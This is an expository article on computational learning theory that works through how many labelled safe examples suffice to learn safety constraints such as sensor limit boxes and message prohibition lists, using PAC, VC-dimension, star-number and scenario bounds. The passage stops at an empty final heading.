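# How many labelled safe examples are needed to learn or refine a set of safety constraints

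## What it means to learn a constraint set from examples

Learning a constraint set from examples means using cases whose status is already known to work out rules that sort every possible case into allowed and forbidden. These rules make up the constraint set, and the cases they allow form the safe set. Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that covers how much data and computing time a learner needs. A learner is any procedure, human or mechanical, that turns examples into rules.

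People often have safe examples, meaning cases that a trusted labeller has marked as allowed, but no complete written rule. An engineer may have logs of a machine running normally, or a company may have a file of messages that its lawyers approved. Many rule sets fit the same examples, including one that allows everything and one that allows only the examples themselves. The practical question is which rules the examples justify, and how many examples are needed before those rules are reliable to a stated degree.

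In the box example, a machine is safe while each of four measured quantities (say temperature, pressure, speed and load) lies between a lower and an upper limit, and all eight limits are unknown. In the prohibition-list example, a company has drawn up 20 candidate prohibitions for outgoing messages, such as "no customer names" or "no unreleased prices". The true rules are an unknown subset of the 20, and a message is safe if it breaks none of the true rules.

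### What the learner has to assume

The hypothesis class is the collection of constraint sets that the learner considers possible. The class for the box is infinite because it contains every choice of the eight limits. The class for the prohibition list contains every subset of the 20 candidates, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible lists.

The learner must fix this class before seeing the data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) shows what can happen without such a restriction, with the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty. A rule that predicts "tasty" only for papayas that exactly match a tasty one in the sample makes no mistakes on the sample. Half of all papayas in this example are tasty, and the rule is wrong half the time on new ones.

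A problem is realizable if the true constraint set belongs to the hypothesis class and every label is correct. Realizability is a strong assumption. It fails for the prohibition list if the company's real rules include a 21st prohibition that nobody wrote down, and for the box if the highest safe pressure depends on the temperature.

The examples must also come from the same source as the cases the constraints will be applied to, and each must be drawn independently of the others. The theory assumes nothing else about the source, so the learner need not know which cases are common and which are rare.

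Under these assumptions a guarantee contains two numbers. The tolerance, ε, is the largest error rate that the guarantee permits. The failure chance, δ, is the probability that the sample was so unrepresentative that the guarantee does not hold. Kearns, Li and colleagues explain why both are unavoidable in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, using a learner that infers from examples of lions which attributes an animal must have to be one. If very small lions exist but are too rare to appear in the sample, the learner wrongly keeps "is large" as a requirement and misjudges a few future lions. The tolerance ε allows for such errors. Now suppose that, by bad luck, every lion in the sample could walk on two legs, as circus lions can. The learner then keeps that requirement too and misjudges most future lions. δ accounts for this risk, which a larger sample reduces but no method eliminates.

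### Two kinds of error

A learned constraint set can be wrong in two ways. It makes a false-safe error when it allows an unsafe case, and a false-unsafe error when it forbids a safe one. In most safety work, false-safe errors are much worse because they let harm happen, while false-unsafe errors needlessly stop a machine or hold up a message.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between allowing unsafe cases and forbidding safe ones. Suppose that of 10,000 cases, 9,900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. A constraint set that allows everything is 99% accurate, even though it allows every unsafe case. Another set that forbids all 100 unsafe cases and, by mistake, 100 safe ones (about 1% of the safe cases) is also 99% accurate. If only 100 of the 10,000 cases were safe, a constraint set that forbids everything would be 99% accurate too, despite being useless.

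Much of the standard theory, including Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's, measures error as a single share of all cases. Kearns and colleagues measure it separately for positive and negative cases. In their model, the learner can request a random case of either kind, each drawn from its own distribution, and the learned rule must err on less than a share ε of each. For safety constraints, this means one limit on the share of safe cases misclassified and another on the share of unsafe cases misclassified. A constraint set that allows everything fails the second limit because it misclassifies every unsafe case.

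The field's founding paper, Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), was stricter still about false-safe errors and required that the learned rule never accept a negative case. The learner receives random positive examples and can also ask an oracle whether a case of its choosing is positive. Valiant suggested that in a real system the oracle might be a human expert or a database of past observations. The rule may reject at most a share 1/h of positive cases, and the procedure may fail with probability at most 1/h. Later work gives these two limits separate parameters, ε and δ. Valiant also required the computation to finish in a feasible number of steps.

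Textbooks usually credit this paper with the model now called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that the credit is inexact, since a PAC learner sees positive and negative examples and may err in both directions. The original model is a closer fit for someone who has only safe examples. It also removes the need to specify how often each kind of unsafe case occurs, which is necessary to guarantee a false-safe error rate above zero. Valiant noted that allowing errors on both sides would require a second probability distribution, over the negative cases. People who have recorded only safe operation seldom have anything to base that distribution on.

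### How many examples a finite class needs

If the hypothesis class is finite, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues set it out in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), building on earlier work. We assume for now that the learner sees both safe and unsafe cases with correct labels, that the problem is realizable, and that ε is a share of all cases.

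A bad constraint set, meaning one whose error is above ε, gives the right answer on a random case with probability below 1−ε. The examples are drawn independently, so the probability that a given bad set gives the right answer on all m of them is at most (1−ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). With ε = 0.01, a given bad set has up to a 37% chance of fitting 100 examples and a chance below 5% of fitting 300.

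That deals with a single bad constraint set which somebody has singled out in advance. The learner picks from a whole class, and any bad member that happens to fit the sample could be its choice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a sample misleading if at least one bad member fits it perfectly. The probability of a misleading sample is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual bad members, and there cannot be more of them than the class has members. Writing |H| for the size of the class, the probability is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no greater than δ and solving for m gives

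m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With at least this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every constraint set in the class that fits the whole sample has error at most ε. The guarantee therefore holds whichever of these sets the learner chooses.

For the prohibition list with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(2^20) is 13.86 and ln(20) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.01 is 1,685.9, so 1,686 examples are enough. About 300 would be enough to expose one particular bad list, and the bound adds the other 1,386 because there are about a million lists to choose from. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of lists, so each further candidate prohibition doubles the number of lists but adds only about 69 examples.

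| Change to the prohibition-list example | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|
| None (20 candidates, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) | 1,686 |
| δ = 0.001 | 2,078 |
| 40 candidates | 3,073 |
| ε = 0.001 | 16,859 |

Tightening the tolerance increases the number of examples needed much more than lowering the chance of failure does. Cutting the failure chance fiftyfold adds fewer than 400 examples, whereas cutting the tolerance tenfold multiplies the total by ten.

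The bound is an upper estimate. Many samples fail to rule out several bad lists at once, and the sum counts each of these samples several times, so fewer examples may be enough. The calculation also depends heavily on realizability, the assumption that some list in the class makes no mistakes. Without it, the learner can only look for the list with the fewest mistakes, and it has to estimate error rates instead of discarding every list that makes a mistake. Lecture notes by Bloch derive a sufficient number of examples for this case, 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², which guarantees an error within ε of the best in the class. For the same 20 prohibitions, this is about 351,000 examples.

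### The same bound with safe examples alone

The derivation assumed that the learner sees both safe and unsafe cases. With only safe examples, the learner must choose its list more carefully, because the empty list, which prohibits nothing, fits any set of them. Valiant's learner starts with all the candidate prohibitions and deletes each one that a safe example breaks, since no safe case can break a true prohibition. It needs no oracle and no unsafe cases. His theorem also allows the candidates to be all the conditions that combine up to a fixed number of yes-or-no attributes, such as "not both an attachment and an outside address".

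In the realizable case, this learner never deletes a true prohibition, so its list always contains all the true prohibitions and perhaps some surplus ones. It therefore never allows an unsafe message, which means its false-safe error is zero. It can only make false-unsafe errors, where a safe message breaks a surplus prohibition that none of the examples broke.

The counting argument applies again, but the m examples are now random draws from the safe cases, and a list is bad if it forbids more than a share ε of safe cases. A bad list allows all m examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, there are at most 2^20 bad lists, and the learner's own list allows all the examples by construction. So 1,686 safe examples are enough for the learned list to forbid at most 1% of safe cases, with probability at least 95%. This bound doesn't limit the share of unsafe cases that the list allows. The learner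 makes no false-safe errors because it drops a prohibition only on evidence. A learner that dropped some prohibitions without evidence could satisfy the same bound and allow any amount of harm.

Valiant derived his own count differently, using the example of an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. The problem is to find how many marbles one must draw so that the types seen account for at least 99% of the urn. While more than 1% of the urn belongs to unseen types, each draw has a better than 1% chance of revealing a new one, and that can happen only S times. Deletions from the list work the same way. As long as the current list forbids more than 1% of safe cases, each new safe example has a better than 1% chance of deleting something, and there are at most 20 deletions to make. His general formula, 2h(S + ln h), gives about 4,921 examples for a tolerance and a failure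 chance of 1% each, while the finite-class bound gives 1,847 at the same settings. Either number is sufficient, so one may use the smaller. The urn argument also shows that most of the examples are drawn while waiting for rare events.

Avoiding false-safe errors here depends entirely on the true rules being among the 20 candidates and the labels being correct. Under those conditions, the learned list makes no such errors even before it has seen any examples, when it still contains all 20 prohibitions. More data makes the list more permissive but never safer. If a 21st prohibition exists that nobody listed, the learned list may allow messages that break it, and even a million safe examples would not reveal the gap.

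### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

There are infinitely many possible boxes, because the limits can be any numbers, so counting members does not work. But a computer stores each limit in a fixed number of bits, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David observe of rectangles, which makes the number of boxes finite. With eight limits of 64 bits each there are at most 2^512 boxes, and at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the finite-class bound gives about 35,800 examples. With 32-bit limits it gives about 18,000. The difference comes only from the precision of the stored limits, and a better measure of richness would not depend on that precision.

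One such measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Blumer and colleagues work it out for boxes, which in two dimensions are upright rectangles. Four cases at the midpoints of a square's sides can be labelled as allowed or not in 16 ways, and for each way some rectangle contains exactly the allowed cases. For example, a flat, wide rectangle contains only the left and right cases, and a rectangle over the upper half contains all but the bottom one. The VC dimension of upright rectangles is therefore at least four.

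Rectangles cannot produce every possible split of five cases into allowed and forbidden, wherever the cases lie. A leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest case make up at most four of the five, so at least one case is left over. Any rectangle that contains the extreme cases also contains the leftover case, which lies between them horizontally and vertically. No rectangle can therefore allow the extreme cases and forbid the leftover one, so the VC dimension of rectangles is exactly four.

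The same reasoning gives a VC dimension of 2n in n dimensions, so the four-quantity box has a VC dimension of eight. A finite class H has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|, because labelling d cases in every possible way requires 2^d different rule sets. For the prohibition list this limit is 20, and the class reaches it if a message can break any one prohibition without breaking the others.

Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial classes and some technical conditions, a fixed number of examples can guarantee learning from any source of cases if and only if the VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is a finite number d, the sample complexity (the number of examples necessary and sufficient for a given ε and δ) grows in proportion to d. Their upper and lower bounds left a gap, which Hanneke (2015) closed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* by showing that the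 best possible learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. For the box, a geometric argument gives more usable counts. These general results are for learners that see both safe and unsafe cases. With safe examples alone, a finite VC dimension is not always enough, as Hanneke and colleagues show with a class of dimension one.

### What such a guarantee never says

An error rate describes a stream of cases. If a learned list forbids at most 1% of safe messages, we can't infer from this whether a particular message it has forbidden is unsafe. The errors also needn't be spread evenly. The 1% could consist of every message that one small department sends, all of them wrongly forbidden.

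The failure chance is also easy to misread. It applies to the procedure before the sample is drawn, and means that at most 5% of the samples the source might deliver lead to a list outside the tolerance. Once the sample is drawn, the list either meets the tolerance or does not. The safe examples used to learn the list cannot show which, because it fits all of them in either case.

Finally, the guarantee covers only cases from the source that supplied the examples. The only assumption Kearns and colleagues make about that source is that it does not change over time. In their lion example, they note that having claws might be enough to distinguish a lion from other circus animals. A learner trained only on circus animals could adopt that rule with a small ε and a small δ, both correctly calculated, and would then classify every wild bear as a lion.

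## Deciding whether safe examples alone can be enough

A constraint set that allows everything fits any collection of safe examples, so a good fit to safe examples alone is no evidence that the rules are accurate. Whether a learner can still succeed depends on the hypothesis class, so one can find out before collecting any data.

### The closure

The closure of a set of safe examples is the set of cases allowed by every constraint set consistent with those examples. In the box example, it is the smallest box containing the examples, with each limit at the lowest or highest recorded value. In the prohibition-list example, it is the set of cases allowed by the list that Valiant's learner produces.

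In the realizable case, the closure never produces a false-safe error. The true constraint set allows all the safe examples, so it is one of the consistent sets. Every consistent set allows every case in the closure, so the true set does too.

A learner that must never mark an unsafe case as safe can approve only cases inside the closure, as Hanneke and colleagues note. If a case lies outside the closure, at least one constraint set consistent with the sample forbids it, and that set could be the true one. The proof depends on correct labels, since a single unsafe case marked as safe can make the true constraints inconsistent with the sample.

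That leaves the false-unsafe error. The closure starts small and grows as examples come in, but for some classes it grows so slowly that no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to bring this error within the tolerance.

### The condition on the hypothesis class

The closure need not belong to the hypothesis class, so a proper learner, which must output a member of the class, cannot always output the closure. An improper learner may output anything, including the closure. It can succeed from safe examples alone if and only if the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension after adding every overlap of finitely many of its safe sets. Success means that for every tolerance and chance of failure, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the source of cases and whichever member of the class is true. The tolerance is a share of all cases, both safe and unsafe.

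One half of the theorem follows quickly from the closure. If the enlarged class has a finite VC dimension, the standard bounds for learning from labelled cases apply to it on the stream of safe cases. These bounds limit the share of safe cases that the closure forbids, and the closure's false-safe error is already zero. The other half requires showing that no learner can succeed when the dimension is infinite, and the proof below uses points on a circle.

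Four authors proved versions of this theorem, and recent papers divide the credit differently. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) credits Natarajan (1987) with showing that proper learners that may make no false-safe errors succeed exactly when the VC dimension is finite and the closure always belongs to the class. It says that Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, and Kivinen (1995) treated improper learners under the same ban on false-safe errors. For the theorem as stated above, which permits both kinds of error, it cites Gereb-Graus's doctoral thesis of 1989. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) says instead that Gereb-Graus, Shvaytser and Kivinen all allowed false-safe errors. For improper learners the condition is the same with or without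 the ban, because whenever any learner succeeds, the closure does too.

### A test one can do by hand

Working out the VC dimension of an enlarged class can be awkward. An equivalent test uses only the original class. Look for a group of cases such that

- some constraint set in the class allows all of them, and
- for each case in the group, some constraint set in the class forbids that case and allows all the others.

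The size of the largest such group is called the one-centred star number. It is a special case of the star number, which *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) introduced for learners that choose which cases to have labelled. In the general version, each constraint set differs from some reference set on exactly one case in the group. In the one-centred version, the reference set allows everything.

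Hanneke and colleagues restate Hanneke's 2024 theorem that the one-centred star number equals the smallest VC dimension of any intersection-closed class containing the original class. A class is intersection-closed if the overlap of any two of its safe sets is also one of its safe sets. Safe examples can therefore be enough if the star number is finite, but not if groups of every size exist.

For the box, the number is eight. An example is a set of eight cases that are normal except that each has a different one of the four quantities unusually high or unusually low, so that every quantity has one high case and one low case. A wide enough box allows all eight, and moving one limit inwards forbids exactly one of them. Nine cases are too many, for the same reason that limits the VC dimension of boxes. Eight cases are enough to include the highest and lowest value of each quantity, and any box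 that allows those eight must also allow the ninth.

For the prohibition list, the number is 20, provided a message can break any one prohibition without breaking the rest. The group then consists of 20 messages that each break a single, different prohibition. A list can forbid one message and allow the rest of the group only if it contains a prohibition that only that message breaks. A group of 21 messages would need 21 different prohibitions, and there are only 20.

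Both classes are intersection-closed (the overlap of two boxes is a box, and merging two lists gives the overlap of their safe sets), so the star number equals the VC dimension. Other classes can have a much larger star number. Suppose a company sends only letters from a set of one million standard letters and knows that at most one is unacceptable. The class has 1,000,001 members, slightly fewer than the 1,048,576 prohibition lists, and its VC dimension is one. With both safe and unsafe examples, the finite-class bound gives about 1,700 examples at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about the same as for the prohibition lists.

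The two classes behave very differently when all the examples are safe. The star number for the letters is 1,000,000, because the company's rules could forbid any one letter and allow the rest. Any letter that has not yet appeared might be the forbidden one, so after 1,700 safe examples the closure allows at most 1,700 letters. If all the letters are equally common, it forbids more than 99.8% of the safe ones. For the prohibition list, the count of 1,686 still applied with only safe examples because the closure was itself one of the lists. It does not apply to the letters, because their closure is not a member of the class.

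A finite class always passes the test, because its star number is smaller than the number of its members. For such a class, the size of the star number matters more than whether it is finite, because its size also sets the scale of the sample complexity.

### Why a straight boundary fails

Suppose a machine is safe while some weighted sum of temperature and pressure stays below a limit, but we know neither the weights nor the limit. On a chart of temperature against pressure, the safe cases lie on one side of an unknown straight line. The class of such constraints has a VC dimension of only three, so the constraint is easy to learn from safe and unsafe examples together.

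Any number of points can be placed on a circle on the chart. A line that misses the circle leaves them all on the safe side, and for each point, a line just inside the circle cuts off only that point. This works however many points there are, so the one-centred star number is unbounded.

To see why this defeats every learner, suppose there are a million possible cases, marked as points on the circle, and the learner gets 1,000 safe examples. In one world, all the cases are safe and equally likely. In another, one case that the learner has not seen is unsafe and makes up half of everything the machine will meet, while the other 999,999 cases are safe and share the other half equally. In both worlds the safe examples look practically the same, like 1,000 random points from the circle, so the learner cannot use them to work out which world it is in or which unseen case to suspect.

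A learner that forbids all the unseen cases forbids at least 99.9% of the safe cases in the first world, while one that allows them all allows the one unsafe case in the second world and is wrong half the time there. Forbidding a randomly chosen share q of the unseen cases does not help. In the second world, the learner then allows the unsafe case with probability 1−q and forbids about a share q of the safe cases. The unsafe case has half the probability and the safe cases together have the other half, so the expected error is close to one half for every q. More examples do not help either, because for any sample size there is a circle with a thousand times as many points.

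When a class fails the test, the closure still makes no false-safe errors, but it is too small to be useful. For straight boundaries, it is the convex hull of the examples, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. This hull contains no point of the circle except the examples already seen.

The argument relies on a source that can put half its probability on one unseen case. Lee and colleagues show that every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable if the learner also has samples from a reference source that limits how concentrated the first source can be.

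### What makes a class pass or fail

The same failure can occur with a single quantity. Suppose a machine is safe at every speed except possibly in one band, where it vibrates, and we don't know the band's position or width. Any group of speeds, however large, passes, because a narrow band can contain any one of them and miss the others. The closure then allows only the exact speeds on record, so safe readings at 1,000 and 1,010 revolutions per minute don't show whether 1,005 is safe.

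Extra knowledge about the rules can make safe examples enough for such a class. If the machine runs between 0 and 3,000 revolutions and the band is at least 100 wide, a band can contain one speed of the group and miss the speeds on either side only if those two speeds are more than 100 apart. That limits the group to about 60 speeds. If an engineer knows the slope of the straight boundary and which side is safe, only its position is unknown and the star number drops to one. With several known slopes, the star number is at most the number of slopes. A box works because the directions of its eight sides are fixed in advance.

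| Form of the rules | VC dimension | One-centred star number |
|---|---|---|
| Box with four quantities | 8 | 8 |
| List drawn from 20 candidate prohibitions | 20 | 20 |
| At most one unacceptable letter in a million | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Straight boundary in the plane, slope unknown | 3 | unbounded |
| Straight boundary, slope and safe side known | 1 | 1 |
| At most one forbidden band, any width | 2 | unbounded |
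| At most one forbidden band, at least 100 wide in a range of 3,000 | 2 | about 60 |

A narrower class, however, is less likely to contain the true rules. If the real band is only 40 revolutions wide, safe examples will not reveal the mistake, just as they would not reveal a 21st prohibition. The assumption therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the physics of the machine.

People often write safety constraints as limits on separate quantities or as lists of prohibitions, and both forms can be learned from safe examples alone. Safe examples are not enough for constraints that trade one quantity off against another at an unknown rate, or for those that may forbid a small set of cases surrounded by safe ones. Lee and colleagues summarise the classical results as showing that "almost no interesting classes" are learnable from safe examples alone, which seems too pessimistic for safety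 constraints.

### Rules in a prescribed form

An accurate closure may still be unusable if a controller accepts only one type of constraint or a regulator requires rules written to a template. These cases need a proper learner, which outputs only constraints of the required form. If the class is intersection-closed and has finite VC dimension, the closure still works, because it already has that form. Otherwise, a proper learner can fail even when an improper one would succeed.

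Ben-David and colleagues prove this with three cases and two constraint sets. One set allows cases 0 and 1, and the other allows cases 0 and 2. If every safe example so far is case 0, the closure allows only case 0. This adds little error, because the other safe case would have appeared by now if it were common. A proper learner has to pick one of the two sets, so it allows case 1 or case 2 without evidence. If it picks wrongly and the unsafe case occurs half the time, its error is one half. A random pick is wrong half the time, and more examples of case 0 do not improve the odds.

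Natarajan conjectured that proper learners always need the closure to belong to the class, even if they are allowed a few false-safe errors. The 2026 paper refutes this. Suppose the cases are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the possible safe sets are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. A sample that contains both 1 and 2 but no other case has the closure {1, 2}, which is not in the class. Exactly one other case must then be safe. The sample doesn't show which, but that case is probably rare because it has not appeared.

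The learner can solve this by picking a number M at random from N candidates and outputting {1, 2, M}. Missing the true third case adds little error because that case is rare. The rules allow any particular unsafe case with probability at most 1/N, so the expected false-safe error is also at most 1/N. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this error exceeds ε is at most 1/(Nε). With N = 2,000, the chance of exceeding 1% is at most 5%. Because the 1/N bound holds for each unsafe case separately, it also limits the share of unsafe cases that the rules allow, even if unsafe cases are very rare.

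Ben-David and colleagues generalise this trick into a condition they call uniform exterior separability. A class meets the condition if, for every η above zero, there is a number M such that every possible sample has a list of M members of the class that fit it, and each case outside the closure is allowed by at most a share η of that list. M may depend on η but not on the sample. A class has a proper learner from safe examples alone if and only if it meets this condition and has a finite VC dimension. The learner picks one member of the list at random. The three-case example fails the condition because every member allows case 1 or case 2, so at least one of these cases is allowed by half or more of any list.

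For safety work, this guarantee is weaker than the closure's, because the rules deliberately allow something without evidence that it is safe, and the false-safe error is small rather than zero. The guarantee also requires later cases to be independent of the draw. Someone who can read the issued rules before choosing the next case can pick the one that was allowed by chance. If the template can be extended to permit several constraints at once, doing so and using the closure is usually better.

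Learning from safe examples alone sometimes requires random choice. Suppose exactly two cases are safe, case 1 and one other, so the possible safe sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and so on. A deterministic learner that has seen only case 1 always names the same second case, so it fails on any source where that case is unsafe and common. A randomized learner succeeds by spreading its guesses. It needs little randomness, since eleven coin tosses are enough to choose among 2,000 candidates.

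The same paper gives two further limits for users of a fixed template. First, one class has a deterministic proper learner but none that always fits its own examples, so any such learner must sometimes forbid a case that the labeller marked as safe. Second, anyone who has to publish or certify the rules would want them to stay unchanged as long as new safe examples agree with them. A proper learner with this property exists only if the VC dimension is finite and the closure always belongs to the class, which is Natarajan's original condition.

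### An undecidable case

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) examines exactly when a deterministic proper learner exists. It starts from three necessary conditions: the class has finite VC dimension, it satisfies uniform exterior separability, and it contains the closure of any single example. If there are only countably many possible cases, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, these conditions are also sufficient. The learner uses the accidental variation between samples instead of coin tosses.

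On extremely large domains this replacement can break down. The paper's main example has a huge set of ordinary cases and a countable supply of extra ones. A safe set is either a single case or all the ordinary cases plus one extra case. Once two different ordinary cases have appeared, a proper learner must either forbid nearly all the ordinary cases or permit an extra case it has never seen, and to succeed it must vary this choice from sample to sample. If the set of ordinary cases is large enough, a theorem of Erdős and Rado guarantees an infinite subset on which the learner makes the same choice for every sample of a given size that has no repeats. The learner then fails when its examples come only from a suitable finite part of that subset.

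For one version of this class, with VC dimension two, the existence of a deterministic proper learner can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent. The existence of a randomized one can be proved from them. The domain of this version is infinitely many steps above the set of whole numbers on the scale of infinite sizes. The domains on which the three conditions are provably insufficient are larger than any set built from the real numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times. Messages and digital sensor readings are finite strings of symbols, and there are only countably many of these, so the three conditions are sufficient for them.

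## Calculating how many safe examples are needed

For the box example, the learner can use the closure, which is the tightest box around the safe examples. In the realizable case, this box makes only false-unsafe errors. The goal is to find how many safe examples are needed for at least a 95% chance that the box forbids at most 1% of safe cases. This means δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, with ε measured as a share of safe cases.

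For the same learner, data and guarantee, four standard calculations give answers between 1,312 and 61,412 safe examples. They differ only in how loose a bound each proof gives. The smallest answer from a calculation whose conditions hold is enough.

### One strip for each limit

A strip runs inwards from the true upper limit on temperature until it contains a share ε/8 of all safe cases, which is 0.125%. Each of the other seven limits has a similar strip. If every strip contains at least one example, the tightest box reaches into all eight, and any safe cases it leaves out lie within the strips. Together the strips contain at most a share ε of the safe cases, so the guarantee holds. The strips only have to exist, so nobody needs to know where they are.

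A single example misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/8, and m independent examples all miss it with probability at most e^(−εm/8). The chance that any of the eight strips stays empty is at most eight times this. Requiring 8e^(−εm/8) to be at most δ gives

m ≥ (8/ε) ln(8/δ) = 800 × 5.075,

or 4,061 examples.

In this argument, each limit may exclude at most 0.125% of safe cases, a share fixed in advance. A sample therefore counts as a failure if its tightest box excludes 0.2% of safe cases at the temperature limit and almost none elsewhere, even though the box excludes far less than 1% in total.

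### Sharing the tolerance among the limits

A better argument applies the 1% to all eight limits combined. Suppose the true upper temperature limit moves inwards until it meets an example, removing the region it crosses. Each of the other seven limits then does the same in turn to what remains, stopping at a different example. The remaining box lies inside the tightest box, so the tightest box leaves out no more safe cases than were removed. More than 1% of safe cases are removed only if the limits met fewer than eight examples while removing the first 1%.

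The blade's path depends on the examples already met and never on those still ahead. The number it meets in the first 1% therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The failure chance is at most

Σ C(m,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(m−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, 7,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of m. The smallest m that brings this sum down to 0.05 is 1,312. With that many examples, the blade meets 13 on average in the first 1%, and the chance that it meets fewer than eight is just under 5%.

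Control engineers also derived this formula through the scenario approach, which Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed from 2005 onwards. The engineer samples constraints that vary at random, called scenarios, and chooses the best decision that satisfies all the sampled ones. For the box, the decision is the eight limits, each safe example adds the constraint that the limits must enclose it, and the best decision is the one with the smallest total width. This is a convex program, an optimization problem in which any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. For a convex program with d variables, the chance that the solution violates more than a share ε of future constraints is at most the binomial sum up to d − 1. The theorem also requires the set of acceptable solutions to have an interior, which is true for boxes because widening an acceptable box always gives another acceptable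 one.

Solving the sum exactly takes a few lines of code. The simpler condition m ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d), used in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives a quick estimate of 2,200 examples for the box.

### Bounds that use only the VC dimension

The same paper also gives a formula for classes where the program is not convex. The aim there is to certify that a machine under random disturbances will stay within a safe region, when the engineers have samples of the disturbances but do not know their distribution. Any certificate that no sampled disturbance violates will be violated by at most a share ε of future ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

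m ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + d ln(40/ε)).

The formula requires independent samples from a single source and a class of finite VC dimension d. The tightest box meets these conditions if we treat a safe case outside the box as a disturbance that violates the certificate. The relevant class is then the outsides of boxes. Its VC dimension is eight, the same as for the boxes themselves, because swapping "allowed" and "forbidden" does not change the number of possible labellings. The formula gives 35,368 examples. Counting the boxes that can be stored with 64-bit limits gave nearly the same number, so using the VC dimension saves almost no examples in this case.

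A bound designed for closures grows more slowly as the tolerance shrinks. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved that for an intersection-closed class, with probability at least 1 − δ, the closure's error is at most

(4/m)(17d + 4 ln(4/δ)).

Solving for m gives a number proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, without the factor ln(40/ε) that multiplies d in the general VC bound. Apart from constant factors, no bound in terms of d, ε and δ that covers all such classes can grow more slowly. For the box, this bound gives 61,412 examples, the largest of the four numbers.

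| Calculation | ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05, four quantities | ε = 0.001 | δ = 0.005 | Five quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strip for each limit | 4,061 | 40,602 | 5,903 | 5,299 |
| Scenario bound, solved exactly | 1,312 | 13,146 | 1,709 | 1,568 |
| General VC bound | 35,368 | 445,776 | 36,519 | 43,662 |
| Closure bound | 61,412 | 614,113 | 65,096 | 75,012 |

The proof of the closure bound shows why it requires the most examples despite having the best growth rate. The proof splits the sample in half. The closure of the first half leaves out some region of safe cases. If the share of cases in that region is already of order d/m, then on the order of d examples from the second half fall in it. Adding examples can only enlarge a closure, so these examples can only shrink the region. An older VC bound, applied inside the region, limits how much of it remains. That bound contains the logarithm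 of the number of examples per dimension, but that number is constant here, so the logarithm is too. The constants 4 and 17 have to be large enough for the argument to work again each time the sample doubles.

The factor ln(40/ε) grows as ε shrinks, but it has little effect at ordinary sample sizes and is only 8.3 at ε = 0.01. For the box, the closure bound is smaller than the general VC bound only at tolerances below about 0.0015%, where both require about 41 million examples. Hanneke also states the older VC bound in a sharper form, which gives 23,395 examples for the box. The closure bound is smaller than this form only beyond about 330 billion examples.

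### Changing the requirements

In the scenario bound, dividing the tolerance by ten multiplies the number of examples by almost exactly ten. The general VC bound grows by a factor of 12.6, because it also contains a logarithm that grows as the tolerance shrinks. Dividing the failure chance by ten adds about 400 examples, or 30%, to the scenario bound.

Adding a fifth quantity adds two limits and raises the number of examples needed by 256. The number of extra examples needed for each further limit falls slowly towards 1/ε, or 100. A machine with 40 quantities has 80 limits and needs about 9,500 examples, roughly seven times as many as the machine with four quantities.

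### Whether fewer examples could be enough

No better proof can bring the number below 1,312 for a learner that must never allow an unsafe case. In *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014) proved that the binomial formula is exact, and not just an upper limit, when exactly one group of d examples determines the answer. Suppose that in every safe case a single quantity is above or below its usual value, by an amount that varies, and that all eight kinds of departure are equally common. Each limit of the tightest box then depends on a different example, and the box leaves out exactly what the blade would peel off. The failure chance with 1,311 examples is therefore slightly above 5%. Approving anything beyond the tightest box risks a false-safe error, so a learner that must avoid such errors cannot do better on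 this source.

In other sources, temperature, pressure, speed and load may rise and fall together. One example may then set four limits at once, and the box will usually approach its full size with fewer examples. The bound still has to cover the least favourable source, because the learner does not know which source it has.

Hanneke reports two lower bounds from 1989 for learners that also see unsafe cases and may err in both directions. Blumer and colleagues proved that any such learner needs at least ((1−ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, which is 297 at the settings used here. With fewer, the learner too often misses a rare but important case. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved a lower bound of (d−1)/(32ε) for failure chances of at most 1%, which gives 22 for the box. Their proof uses a source with one very common case and several rare ones. A small sample misses many of the rare cases,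 so the learner can only guess their labels. Together, the bounds show that the number of examples must grow in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, but their constants are as loose as those of the upper bounds. The peeling argument also works for these learners, so the number they need for the box lies between 297 and 1,312.

### The logarithmic gap

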